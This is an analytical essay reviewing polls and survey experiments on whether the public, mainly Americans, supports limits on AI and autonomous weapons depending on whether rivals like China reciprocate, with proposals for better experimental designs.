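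Their position makes sense because the two questions involve different comparisons. In the scores used earlier for the AI race, people deciding whether to build when China is already building choose between 2 (both race) and 0 (only China races). People considering an agreement choose between 4 (both hold back) and 2. News that China is building makes the first choice more urgent, but 4 is still better than 2. Some people may want to build the weapons so that the United States has something to trade away in negotiations.

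The rise in support for building also suggests that people who switch to supporting the weapons see the situation more as an assurance game than as a prisoner's dilemma. News about China should affect their choice only in the assurance game, where the best choice depends on what China does. If they do see it that way, reliable inspections might be enough to persuade them to support a limit, even without heavy penalties.

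That reading depends on people thinking strategically, and the results for allies give some reason to doubt that they do. A French autonomous weapon does not threaten the United States, yet DiGiuseppe and colleagues found that news about allies also raised support. Respondents may have inferred that if allies were building the weapons, rivals must be too, or that the weapons work, or that respectable countries no longer consider them shameful. The researchers conclude that security concerns can override opposition to such weapons. Their experiment supports that conclusion for rivals, but imitation could explain at least part of the effect of news about allies.

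The researchers also found that Americans who perceived more competition from other countries were more supportive of using lethal AI weapons, as were those who favoured militarism or US dominance. These correlations are weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who already support the weapons may be more inclined to perceive foreign competition.

### What the unchanged support for cooperation can and can't tell us

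The effect on support for cooperation may be small rather than zero. Suppose an experiment divides 2,500 people equally among three groups, who read about rivals, about allies or about neither, and half of each group supports cooperation. The 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups is then about 5 points, so the researchers could easily miss a change of 3 points. A significant effect on weapons and an insignificant one on cooperation also don't show that the two effects differ.

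Opposing reactions could also cancel out. Reading that China is building autonomous weapons might convince some people that a treaty is urgent and others that China would never comply with one. If so, adding inspections to the proposal could greatly increase support, because they would reassure the doubters without making a treaty seem less urgent to the others.

Even a true effect of zero wouldn't show that Americans would accept limits without China, because "global cooperation" already implies that other countries take part. Respondents who learn that China is building the weapons also have no evidence that it would refuse to sign a treaty, and may well think it is building them because no treaty exists. To test whether support for a limit depends on reciprocity, researchers have to vary whether rivals accept the limit.

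For the same reason, the 14-point rise in the Gallup poll is a poor estimate of how much China's participation would add to support for an AI treaty. It measures how many more people want a weapon when others have it. Respondents didn't have to consider cheating, inspections or the burden of compliance, as they would with a treaty. The poll is an even worse guide to support for a cap on civilian AI models, because people may have no moral objection to building them.

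### Do the American findings apply elsewhere?

There is some evidence that people in other countries think about AI weapons in similar ways, but the two main cross-national studies didn't test how people react when a rival builds these weapons.

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous defence system was rated least appropriate in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Differences between countries accounted for only 5% of the variation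 in overall support for military AI, and differences between people in the same country accounted for the rest.

The study's evidence about rivals is indirect. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who trusted Russia less were slightly more supportive of military AI. Each one-point drop in trust went with about 0.05 points more support, so on seven-point scales the most and least trusting people would differ by only about 0.3 points. Trust in China had no clear relationship with support in any country, including Taiwan and the United States. That is surprising if fear of China drives American support for AI weapons, although general trust in a country is a crude measure of what people think its military is building.

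People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to be less supportive. The researchers suggest that some people may think, "if AI is dangerous, we need it too, because our enemies will have it." They add that their data can't separate this from other explanations, such as that people who worry about AI also tend to think it is powerful. People with more confidence in international rules were also slightly more supportive of military AI, which the researchers had not expected either. This fits the American finding that support for weapons can rise without support for cooperation falling.

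*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, gives more direct evidence that people in different countries respond to context in similar ways. Their experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong targets and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. But people who don't care whether they are fighting terrorists or a state might still care whether the other side has autonomous weapons.

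Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons than respondents in the other three countries. Some may have been reluctant to criticise their own military in a survey. If the difference is real, an agreement might win less support from the Chinese public than from the American public. The difference could also mean that more people in China already assume the United States is building the weapons, in which case an American commitment to stop might change their minds. Researchers could test this by randomly telling Chinese respondents either that the United States is building autonomous weapons or that it has agreed to a shared ban, then asking whether China should build them.

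## Testing whether people accept limits that rivals have not accepted

If Americans supported AI limits only when rivals accepted them too, almost nobody would want the United States to adopt a limit that China had not adopted. In the main recent polls, pollsters didn't explicitly describe a unilateral limit, but in several they asked people to weigh AI safety against speed, or against the US position in the race with China. These questions come close, because a limit would make the United States fall behind China only if China held back less.

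### Does support fall as the cost becomes more explicit?

The mildest drawback in these polls is slower AI development. In 2025, 80% of US adults told Gallup that they wanted the government to keep its safety and security rules for AI, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", as Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. In a March 2025 poll by Change Research, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive globally, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026).

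That December, Fox News (2025) asked voters which of two options should be the top priority for US policy on AI. 80% chose "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States", and 19% chose "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations". But neither option mentions a drawback, so people could choose careful development and still expect the United States to stay ahead.

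Three polls from 2026 explicitly mentioned the risk of falling behind. In September, respondents to a Politico poll split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). In April, Change Research again found a majority for stricter rules, this time at the risk of ceding the lead to China. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict regulation that might let countries like China become the world leader.

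The table lists the polls from the least to the most explicit cost.

| Poll | Sample | What caution might cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Slower development | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster, 11% unsure |
| Change Research, 23–28 March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Less competitive US companies | Majority for stricter rules |
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | The lead over China and others (implied) | 80% careful, 19% rapid, 1% unsure |
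| Politico, September 2026 | Americans | Potentially falling behind | Split |
| Change Research, 3–7 April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Potentially ceding the lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Napolitan News Service, 9–10 March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | A country like China becoming world leader | 43% say light regulation is riskier, 33% strict regulation, 23% unsure |

Support for caution falls along this order, though not at every step. Caution beats speed by 71 points in the Gallup poll, 61 in the Fox News poll and only 10 in the Napolitan poll. But no poll in the table found a clear majority for speed, even when the question mentioned that China might take the lead.

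That is hard to reconcile with strictly conditional support. Anyone who would accept a limit without China is not a conditional supporter, so conditional supporters can't outnumber the people who don't choose caution. If we read the Fox News result as support for a unilateral limit, at most 20% of voters are conditional supporters. The Napolitan result gives a maximum of 57%, including everyone who was unsure.

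Both figures measure support for limits that rivals have not accepted only if respondents pictured China continuing without limits of its own, and some of them probably didn't. The Gallup wording is especially weak because it mentions no other country, so a person who agreed that AI should develop more slowly may have imagined the whole world slowing down. The polls also concern "rules" or "careful development" in general, and someone who supports those might reject a hard cap on the size of AI models.

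The polls also don't show how much China's participation would add to public support, because none of them included a version in which China accepts the same rules.

### Why differences between pollsters are not an experiment

The threat from China was more explicit in the Napolitan poll (43%) than in the Fox News poll (80%), but the polls differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to this difference.

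- Fox News asked what the top priority for policy should be. Napolitan asked which course was riskier. Some people may think strict regulation is the riskier course and still want it because they expect larger benefits.
- Only 1% of Fox News respondents gave no opinion, compared with 23% of Napolitan's. Most of the Fox News interviews took place by phone with a live interviewer, while Napolitan's respondents answered online. People who would have picked "careful development" over the phone may have settled for "not sure" on a screen.
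- Fox News offered "careful development", which sounds sensible to almost everyone. Napolitan's alternative was "strict government regulations", and some people dislike those on principle.

The Gallup question also differs, because it was about maintaining rules, and its faster option involved reducing them. Change Research asked about stricter rules, which is a bigger demand. The dates matter too, since AI advanced a great deal between spring 2025 and September 2026.

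A single pollster could solve most of these problems with a split sample. Each respondent would read that the United States should adopt a particular limit on AI, followed by one of five randomly assigned endings: nothing more, "even if AI develops more slowly", "even if the United States might lose its lead", "even if China gets ahead", or "and China has adopted the same limit". With 1,000 people per version, the margin of error on the difference between any two would be about 4 points. The pollster could then compare how much support falls when people read that China gets ahead with how much it rises when they read that China has adopted the same limit.

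Poll questions would also be more informative if they specified how far ahead China would get. A person might accept a limit that put the United States six months behind but reject one that put it five years behind. None of the polls in the table specifies a length of time, so two people who gave the same answer may have had very different gaps in mind.

In one older poll, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked voters whether they preferred policies that limit AI development in the United States or policies that enable Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible. It asked the same voters again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for fast development rose by 14 points to 33%, but 50% still preferred limits.

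This comparison is better than one between different pollsters' results because the people and the question stayed the same. But it has the usual weaknesses of a follow-up question, and respondents heard a one-sided argument that didn't mention China accepting limits. The result suggests that the threat from China changes some people's minds about unilateral limits, but far fewer than we would expect if support depended strictly on rivals accepting limits too.

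### Wanting to lead and wanting limits

Other surveys show that most Americans care whether the United States leads in AI, so indifference probably doesn't explain why people choose caution in these polls. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), by the research institute RAND, reports that 72% of 2,000 people rated the importance of US world leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% rated it 10. RAND concluded that the public shares the Trump administration's view of AI as a race the country must win.

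The numbers don't fully support that conclusion, because a 6 out of 10 may mean only that something is fairly important. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which used labels instead of numbers, reports less enthusiasm. Of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not at all important. The first two groups total 77%, close to RAND's 72%, so the surveys probably measured similar opinions and described them differently.

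Ratings of this kind also let a person call every goal very important, so they are more informative when people rate several goals side by side. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in late September 2026. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

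Many people want both AI safety rules and a US lead in AI. In the Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted to maintain safety rules even if development slowed, and 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have held both views. In March 2025, Swartz also found majority support both for stricter rules at home and for maintaining America's lead while slowing China's AI development.

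This is consistent, because someone can value the lead but value safety more. Others may think that careful development is the best way to stay ahead, because a serious accident would set the whole industry back. Some will also want to slow China down, for instance by withholding advanced chips, so for them a unilateral limit at home doesn't mean letting China catch up.

Many Americans may not see slower AI development as a loss. In the AP-NORC survey, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and only 8% too slowly, as Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Among the 70% of voters who told Change Research in February 2026 that AI would change their lives within five years, 43% expected the change to be negative and 25% positive. A voter who expects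 AI to make life worse gives up little by accepting a delay, so we can't tell from that voter's answer to the Gallup question how much they would sacrifice for safety.

Beliefs about which country is ahead also make answers harder to interpret. According to Pew Research Center, 36% of Americans think China is more advanced in developing AI and only 12% think the United States is. Another 18% see them as equal, and 33% aren't sure. A question about risking the US lead therefore makes little sense to many respondents. Some may dismiss the risk because they think China has already won, while others may want to hurry because they think the United States is behind. A pollster could separate these reactions by first asking who is ahead, or by telling respondents how large the gap is.

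Age differences also suggest that views about leadership influence how people answer. Only 26% of adults under 30 told Pew that US leadership was extremely or very important, against 56% of those aged 65 and over. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in the Fox News poll, voters under 30 were more likely to favour careful development than those aged 65 and over, although majorities of both did. Young people may see less to lose if the US falls behind, in which case their support for limits should depend less on what China does.

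RAND also found that people who know more about AI applications consider US leadership more important but are no more worried about China leading. The researchers infer that this worry comes from broader attitudes to China rather than fears about AI. If they are right, explaining how an AI limit works may do little to reassure people who oppose it because of China.

### What arms-race messages changed in 2018

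The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early experiment on these competing goals in 2018 and published it in 2019. All respondents read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and other uses. Some also read one of three short news articles, described in the chapter on the experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*.

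| Article | Argument | Person quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-nationalist | The US should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official |
| Risks of an arms race | The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk |
| One common humanity | The race could increase that risk, and AI should serve all people | Stephen Hawking |

Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

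On average, Americans weakly agreed with both investing more in military AI and cooperating. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so people who wanted more military AI were about as likely as others to want cooperation. Among those who favoured cooperation, 29% also favoured more military investment.

The articles did little to change these opinions, except for the one quoting Musk, which reduced the strength of people's agreement with military investment by 27%. This figure is not the share of people who changed their minds. No article clearly affected support for cooperation, including the one that urged Americans to stay ahead of China.

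The nationalist article may have failed because its appeal to stay ahead added little to what participants had already read. All of them, including those who saw no article, had read about an arms race with China. An experiment that told the comparison group nothing about China might have found a larger effect.

Why the Musk article worked and the Hawking article didn't is harder to explain, since both warned of a catastrophic war. The appeal to humanity might have distracted readers from the danger, or they might have trusted Musk more on this subject. The difference could also be due to chance. With three articles and two statements, there were six comparisons. If none of the articles had any real effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

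The experiment shows that many Americans would accept giving up some advantages as part of a deal with China. It can't show whether they would do so without a deal, because the statement describes cooperation by both countries. It also dates from several years before most people had used an AI chatbot, so its averages are a poor guide to opinion in 2026.

### Would people back a first move?

A unilateral limit can be temporary. The United States could adopt a cap for one year, invite China to do the same, and drop the cap if China refused. People who reject an open-ended unilateral limit might accept this one because it is a way to get China to reciprocate.

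The scores used earlier for the AI race show when such a gamble makes sense. Suppose both countries are racing and each gets 2 a year. If the United States adopts the cap and China keeps racing, the United States gets 0 and so loses 2 during the trial year. If China then joins, each gets 4 a year, which is 2 more than before. Let r be the chance that China joins and n the number of years that the joint cap would last. The average gain from going first is

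2rn − 2

This is above zero when r is greater than 1/n. If the joint cap would last five years, going first makes sense if China is more than 20% likely to follow. But if the United States lost 8 instead of 2 from a single year of restraint, the chance would have to be above 80%. The loss from the trial year matters so much because a rival can use that year to build a lasting lead. The calculation also assumes that China would not secretly cheat after joining.

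In the 2018 survey, Americans judged how likely it was that the two countries could cooperate on various AI problems. The average answer ranged from 40% for preventing AI-assisted surveillance that violates privacy to 48% for making AI systems act in line with human values. These answers don't measure how likely the other country would be to follow an American first move. Still, a person who put r at 48% would accept the gamble if the trial year meant a loss of 2 and refuse it if the loss was 8.

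More direct evidence on first moves comes from tariffs. During the US–China trade war, researchers ran matched survey experiments in both countries that varied who cut tariffs first and how the other side responded. When the other country went first, most people approved of their own government cutting tariffs in return. Approval ranged from 67% to 72% among Americans and from 77% to 84% among Chinese respondents, depending on whether their government cut by less than the other country, the same amount or more.

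Going first was riskier because approval dropped sharply in both countries when the other side gave back less than it had received. For an AI cap, the equivalent would be China responding to an American limit with a much looser one. An American president who went first could therefore start with public support and lose it because of China's response.

Americans, however, seemed to be more concerned with fairness than with gaining an advantage. They were less approving when their own government failed to return a Chinese concession than when China failed to return an American one, even though the first outcome left the United States $100 billion better off relative to China in the experiment. People who think this way might want the United States to match a Chinese AI limit even if they believed it could get away with racing.

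Tariffs differ from AI limits in ways that make a first move easier. A government can see within days whether its rival has cut tariffs, and can raise its own again if the rival hasn't. Lower tariffs also reduce prices at home, so the country that goes first benefits even if nobody follows. A country that pauses AI training can't recover the lost time, and it may never find out whether its rival paused too. The tariff experiments are therefore better evidence that people would respond to a rival's restraint than that they would support going first on AI.

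Support also depends on which leader makes the offer. In survey experiments published in 2019, the political scientists Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found that a hawkish president gets more support at home than a dovish one for a conciliatory move towards an adversary, partly because voters have more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursues it. Their later work studied the public in the country receiving such an offer, whose response can also depend on the foreign leader's reputation. The same AI cap might therefore be more popular if a president known for being tough on China proposed it.

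A survey about a first move on AI should therefore say who is proposing it, or at least describe the same kind of leader to everyone. It should also vary how the rival responds. Each respondent could read that the United States has capped AI training for a year and that China has matched the cap, adopted a weaker one or done nothing, and then say whether the United States should keep its cap. Asking another random group about the cap before China has responded would show how many people support going first, and comparing the groups would show how much of that support depends on China following.

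## Varying participation, monitoring and penalties in one experiment

Conjoint experiments can vary the rival's behaviour, inspections and penalties all at once, so they can show which matters most to people, which a survey that varies only the rival's behaviour can't. The model for these experiments comes from climate policy, where each country pays for its own emission cuts but shares the benefits with everyone, including countries that do nothing.

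### Climate agreements with six features

In the summer of 2012, the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults each in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and 2,500 in the United States. Bechtel and Scheve (2012), in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, describe the experiment in this survey, and they published the final version in 2013 as *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*. Each person saw four pairs of possible agreements and chose one from each pair. They also rated how likely they would be to vote for each agreement in a referendum, from 1 to 10. These were the options, with the amounts that Americans saw:

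| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Monthly cost to the average household | $53, $107, $160, $213 or $267 |
| Who pays | Only rich countries; rich countries more than poor ones; in proportion to current emissions; in proportion to past emissions |
| Participating countries | 20, 80 or 160 out of 192 |
| Share of current emissions covered | 40%, 60% or 80% |
| Who monitors compliance | Own government, an independent commission, the United Nations or Greenpeace |
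| Penalty for missing the target, per household per month | None, $11, $32 or $43 |

These options combine into 2,880 possible agreements. Respondents judged 68,000 proposals, so each agreement appeared about 24 times on average, which is far too few to measure support for any one of them. But each option appeared thousands of times, so the estimate of its average effect is fairly precise.

Cost mattered most. Across the four countries, people were 10 percentage points less likely to choose an agreement that cost 1% of GDP than one that cost 0.5%. Compared with an agreement among 20 countries, they were 9 points more likely to choose one with 80 countries and 15 points more likely to choose one with 160. A Stanford University press release (Jordan, 2013, *A new approach to making climate treaties work*) gives 15 points for an increase from 20 to 80 countries, but the working paper gives that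 figure for an increase from 20 to 160.

Bechtel and Scheve also calculated how much more people in each country would pay for each feature. Americans, for example, would pay $80 a month more for an agreement with 160 countries than for one with 20. Since every extra $10 a month made Americans 1.7 points less likely to choose an agreement, $80 corresponds to 8 × 1.7 = 13.6 points. The same conversion gives approximate effects for the other features and countries, in percentage points:

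| Change | France | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 countries to 80 | +8 | +11 | +11 | +8 |
| From 20 countries to 160 | +14 | +17 | +19 | +14 |
| From own government to independent commission | +6 | +8 | +6 | +4 |
| From no penalty to a low one | +5 | +5 | +1 | +1 |
| From no penalty to a medium one | +1 | +1 | −5 | −4 |
| From no penalty to a high one | −3 | −2 | −7 | −9 |

The number of countries appears to matter most of the three conditions, but that depends on the options the researchers compared. Going from 20 countries to 160 is a large change, and an experiment that compared 150 with 160 would probably have found almost no effect. The monitoring options differed less, because every agreement had some kind of monitor. The 4-point effect among Americans comes from comparing an independent commission with self-monitoring, and it might have been larger if the comparison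 had been with no monitoring.

The choice of monitor could also reduce support. People who were lukewarm about climate cooperation preferred monitoring by their own government to monitoring by the United Nations or Greenpeace. Bechtel and Scheve suggest these people feared that the two organisations would push for deeper cuts. An American who distrusts the UN might react the same way to UN inspectors in a data centre, even if they want China's compliance checked.

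### Why heavier penalties lowered support

People in all four countries liked a high penalty less than no penalty. That seems to count against the enforcement condition, but the wording could also explain it. The experiment expressed the penalty as a monthly cost to the average household in a country that missed its target. An American who read "$43 per month" may well have pictured an addition to their own bills. Someone who wants China punished for breaking an AI cap has a different penalty in mind, and could dislike the climate version purely out of self-interest.

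The penalties were also too small to deter a country determined to cheat. The highest was $43 a month, while the cheapest agreement cost $53 a month to comply with. A country that made no cuts would save money even if it was certain to be caught. The same is true of the amounts used in the other three countries. So we can learn very little from the experiment about demand for penalties that would make cheating unprofitable.

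Detection and penalties should reinforce each other, yet Bechtel and Scheve found no systematic interactions between the features of an agreement. Each of the 16 combinations of monitor and penalty appeared about 4,250 times, which gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 3 points for an interaction involving two monitors and two penalties, so the sample was large enough to reveal a big interaction. But if no penalty in the experiment could deter cheating, respondents had little reason to value penalties more when monitoring was good. An AI treaty with serious sanctions might produce a different result.

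### Effectiveness or fairness?

People might prefer broad agreements because these do more to slow global warming, or because they think it unfair to pay while others don't. Bechtel and Scheve looked for evidence of both motives by comparing different kinds of respondents.

To test the role of effectiveness, the researchers asked people before the experiment whether they supported international cooperation to cut emissions even at significant cost. Going from 20 countries to 160 raised the chance of choosing an agreement by 20 percentage points among those who did, but by only 9 points among everyone else. That makes sense if participation matters because it cuts emissions, since people who don't much want the cuts have less reason to care how many countries make them. Penalties followed a similar pattern. Supporters of cooperation were about 4 points more likely to choose an agreement with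 a low penalty than one with none. The others showed no such preference and were less likely to choose one with a medium penalty.

This question may measure a liking for international cooperation as well as a desire for lower emissions. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with two questions that don't mention other countries. They asked respondents how important it was for their own country to cut emissions and how much of their income they would spend on doing so, and found the same pattern.

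A harder objection to answer is that people with little interest in climate policy were much more sensitive to cost. If someone nearly always picks the cheaper agreement, nothing else can affect their choices much, whatever they believe about effectiveness.

The researchers measured reciprocity with a game in which respondents had a chance to win one of two Amazon gift cards. They could give part of their card to the other winner, who would receive double the amount. Respondents said how much they would give if the other person gave them 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. Someone who matches every gift is highly reciprocal. People who always give the same amount, whether 50 or nothing, are not, so the less reciprocal group includes both generous and selfish people.

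The more reciprocal half of the sample was almost twice as sensitive to the number of participating countries as the other half. This fits a fairness motive, because the game used to measure reciprocity had nothing to do with the climate. But the difference could partly reflect attention. A person who clicks through the survey without reading may give the same answer to every version of the game and also ignore the features of the agreements. Where attentive and inattentive respondents differed, the attentive ones did react more strongly.

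The experiment also varied the number of countries separately from the share of emissions they produced, and the number mattered much more. Americans would pay an extra $80 a month for an agreement with 160 countries instead of 20, but only an extra $20 for one covering 80% of emissions instead of 40%. If people were thinking only about effectiveness, the share of emissions should have mattered more. Perhaps they wanted other countries to do their part regardless of how much it helped. They may also have found "160 countries" easier to picture than "80% of current emissions", or taken a long list of members as a sign that the agreement was a good one.

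People's reasons for wanting broad participation matter for AI, because only a few countries can train the most advanced models. A cap among those countries would remove most of the danger, so people who care about effectiveness should be satisfied. People who just like broad agreements might still want another hundred countries to sign.

A later experiment involving Bechtel tested reciprocity more directly by varying what other countries paid. ECONtribute, a German economics research cluster, reports that when monthly household costs at home rose (in Germany, from €39 to €77), support fell by 7 points if carbon prices abroad stayed low and by about 5 points if other industrialised countries also imposed high costs. High costs abroad therefore offset less than a third of the drop in support.

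### General support and support for a specific agreement

The 2012 survey also shows how much support can shrink when people see the details. Before the experiment, 51% of Americans supported international cooperation on emissions even at significant cost. When they rated specific agreements, only 32% gave a score of 6 or more out of 10. In France the figures were 68% and 45%.

Part of the drop comes from the random design, which produced many agreements that no government would propose, such as one that costs $267 a month and includes only 20 countries. Still, polls that find 80% support for AI safety rules resemble the general question more than the specific one, so a detailed AI treaty may well get less support than that.

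Better design can win back some of that support. Jordan reports that changing an agreement's features turned majority rejection into majority acceptance in three of the four countries and raised support in the United States from 29% to 47%. Bechtel and Scheve acknowledge that lower cost explains a large part of the increase, so reciprocity and enforcement can't be credited with all of it. In a similar comparison in the working paper, both agreements had 160 members, but the cost fell from 2% of GDP to 0.5%.

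### The closest AI equivalent

Twelve years later, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv ran a similar experiment on AI, reported in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*. Between June and August 2024, they surveyed 45,135 adults in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which together account for over 75% of global investment in AI development. Respondents compared pairs of proposals for international AI governance, chose the one they preferred and rated both.

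| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Participating countries | 40, 80, 120 or 160 out of 195 |
| Who leads the drafting | United Nations, European Union, United States, China, or India and Brazil |
| Enforcement | None, domestic, multilateral or global |
| Subject | User data, job displacement, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons or AI risks in general |

Broad participation had the strongest effect on support. Respondents also preferred some forms of enforcement to none, and in all six countries they favoured proposals led by the United Nations. The Columbia Data Science Institute, where Raviv was a postdoctoral researcher, described the findings as broad support for "inclusive, enforceable, and neutrally administered AI regulation".

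The order of importance matches that in the climate experiment, so the preference for broad participation is less likely to be specific to emissions. But as in that experiment, the order depends on the options offered, and the range for participation, 40 to 160 countries, is very wide.

Gallego and colleagues chart their country results without giving exact numbers. The chart's scales run from roughly 40% to 55%, so the most and least popular options within a feature probably differ by no more than 15 or 20 points in any country. Another chart shows how many people supported at least four of the six proposals they rated. Its scale stops at 50%, so the share was apparently about half or less. "Broad support" may therefore fairly describe attitudes to the most popular designs, but not to the whole range of proposals.

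Respondents named autonomous weapons and job losses most often as their main worries, yet they preferred agreements that protect user data. Gallego and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest that people may expect governance to work better for privacy. If so, people might choose an AI limit partly by how enforceable it seems, and a cap on training could lose support if it sounds impossible to check.

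### Does a 160-country agreement include China?

An American who cares whether China joins an agreement learns little from the number of participating countries, because an agreement among 160 countries could leave China out and one among 40 could include every country with advanced AI. In climate policy, for example, the Kyoto Protocol went ahead without the United States, historically the largest emitter of carbon dioxide.

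Suppose an American assumes that an agreement's members are drawn at random from the 195 countries. China then has a 21% chance of belonging to a 40-country agreement and an 82% chance of belonging to a 160-country one. If China's participation adds 13 points of support and nothing else about the membership matters, going from 40 countries to 160 adds 0.62 × 13, or about 8 points. But we could see the same 8 points if Americans assumed that China had joined in both cases and preferred larger agreements. We can't distinguish these explanations using the effect of the number of countries, so that effect is not an estimate of the reciprocity condition.

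The drafting feature is a partial indicator of the rival's participation, since a country that leads the drafting will presumably sign. It doesn't solve the problem, because Americans may also expect China to draft a treaty in its own favour, but it does allow a useful test with the existing data. If Americans like large agreements mainly because these are more likely to include China, the number of countries should matter less when China leads the drafting. If it matters just as much, they probably value broad participation for other reasons.

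The enforcement feature is similarly ambiguous. "Domestic enforcement" could mean that each government fines its own companies, which would put no pressure on a government that wants to cheat. "Global enforcement" suggests an international body that detects and punishes violations. The experiment didn't vary monitoring separately, so people who chose global enforcement may have wanted inspectors, penalties or both. It also didn't specify how severe the penalties would be, and in the climate experiment, severity determined whether penalties raised or lowered support.

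The proposals also didn't mention any cost. In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, a separate analysis of survey data from the same six countries, Gallego and Kuo found that in most policy areas, arguments about the costs of regulation lowered support more than the other arguments they tested. If each proposal had a stated cost, people might still prefer broad participation, but the climate results suggest that cost would influence their choices most.

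The researchers could still use the data to check whether enforcement adds more support when more countries take part. With six proposals per person, each combination of participation and enforcement came up about 17,000 times, enough to detect an interaction of around 2 points in the pooled sample.

### National or international rules

Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether people want international AI rules at all. Their December 2025 experiment included 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to improve safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms developed the rules, and whether the rules applied at the national or international level. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

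People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. When the two proposals in a pair had different aims, people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time. They chose international rules over national ones about 53% of the time.

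The preference for international rules was also 2.8 points stronger in the last of the three areas a person considered than in the first, a difference nearly as large as the average preference. People may have come to like international rules more as they thought about the subject, or started to answer more mechanically. Either way, many probably didn't hold a firm view when the survey began.

People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules to national ones. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a cap, were exceptions. Americans showed no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental policy, where public preferences tend to reflect a country's competitive position. If the same is true of AI, citizens of the leading AI powers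 see more to lose from shared rules.

That would be bad news for an agreement between the United States and China, but the evidence for it is weak. A proposal for rules "at the international level" left out which countries would take part, how anyone would check compliance and what would happen to violators. An American who wants China to face the same cap might still reject international rules, fearing that foreign officials would control American companies while China ignored the rules. Inspections and penalties could change this person's mind. The experiment varied none of the three conditions, so it can't show whether they would.

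The lack of a clear American preference could also reflect disagreement. Across the seven countries, people who favour working with other countries even if it means giving up some national sovereignty were keener on international rules. If Americans are divided along these lines, a treaty might have firm supporters and firm opponents even though the average preference is close to zero.

A preference for national rules among Chinese respondents is compatible with the finding that broad participation is popular. Gallego and colleagues offered only international proposals, so a Chinese respondent who preferred national rules still had to choose between a smaller agreement and a larger one.

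### An experiment that would test all three conditions

A better test for AI could start with a single yes-or-no question about the cap on training large models. Each of 4,000 Americans would read one of four versions, picked at random. The cap would cover the United States alone, the United States and China, both countries with inspections, or both with inspections and trade sanctions. The US–China versions without inspections or penalties would say so. This part would show whether each added condition raises support and whether a majority supports the complete package. But it would measure the effect of penalties only when there are inspections, and it couldn't separate the effect of China joining from the effect of other countries joining.

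The same people would then compare four pairs of international agreements with these features:

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Countries that accept the cap | US and its allies without China; US and China; all countries with advanced AI, including China |
| Who checks compliance | Each government checks itself; inspectors from an independent body; inspectors from the other member countries |
| What a violator faces | No penalty; trade sanctions that cost less than it gained by cheating; trade sanctions that cost much more |
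| Delay to new AI products | 6 months; 2 years; 5 years |

Naming China means respondents don't have to guess which countries are included, as they would with a 160-country agreement. Comparing support for the US–China cap with support for a cap covering every country with advanced AI shows whether Americans want other countries to join. Defining penalties relative to the gain from cheating corrects the main weakness of the climate version. The delay gives each proposal a drawback, so researchers can express the value of the other features in months that people are willing to wait.

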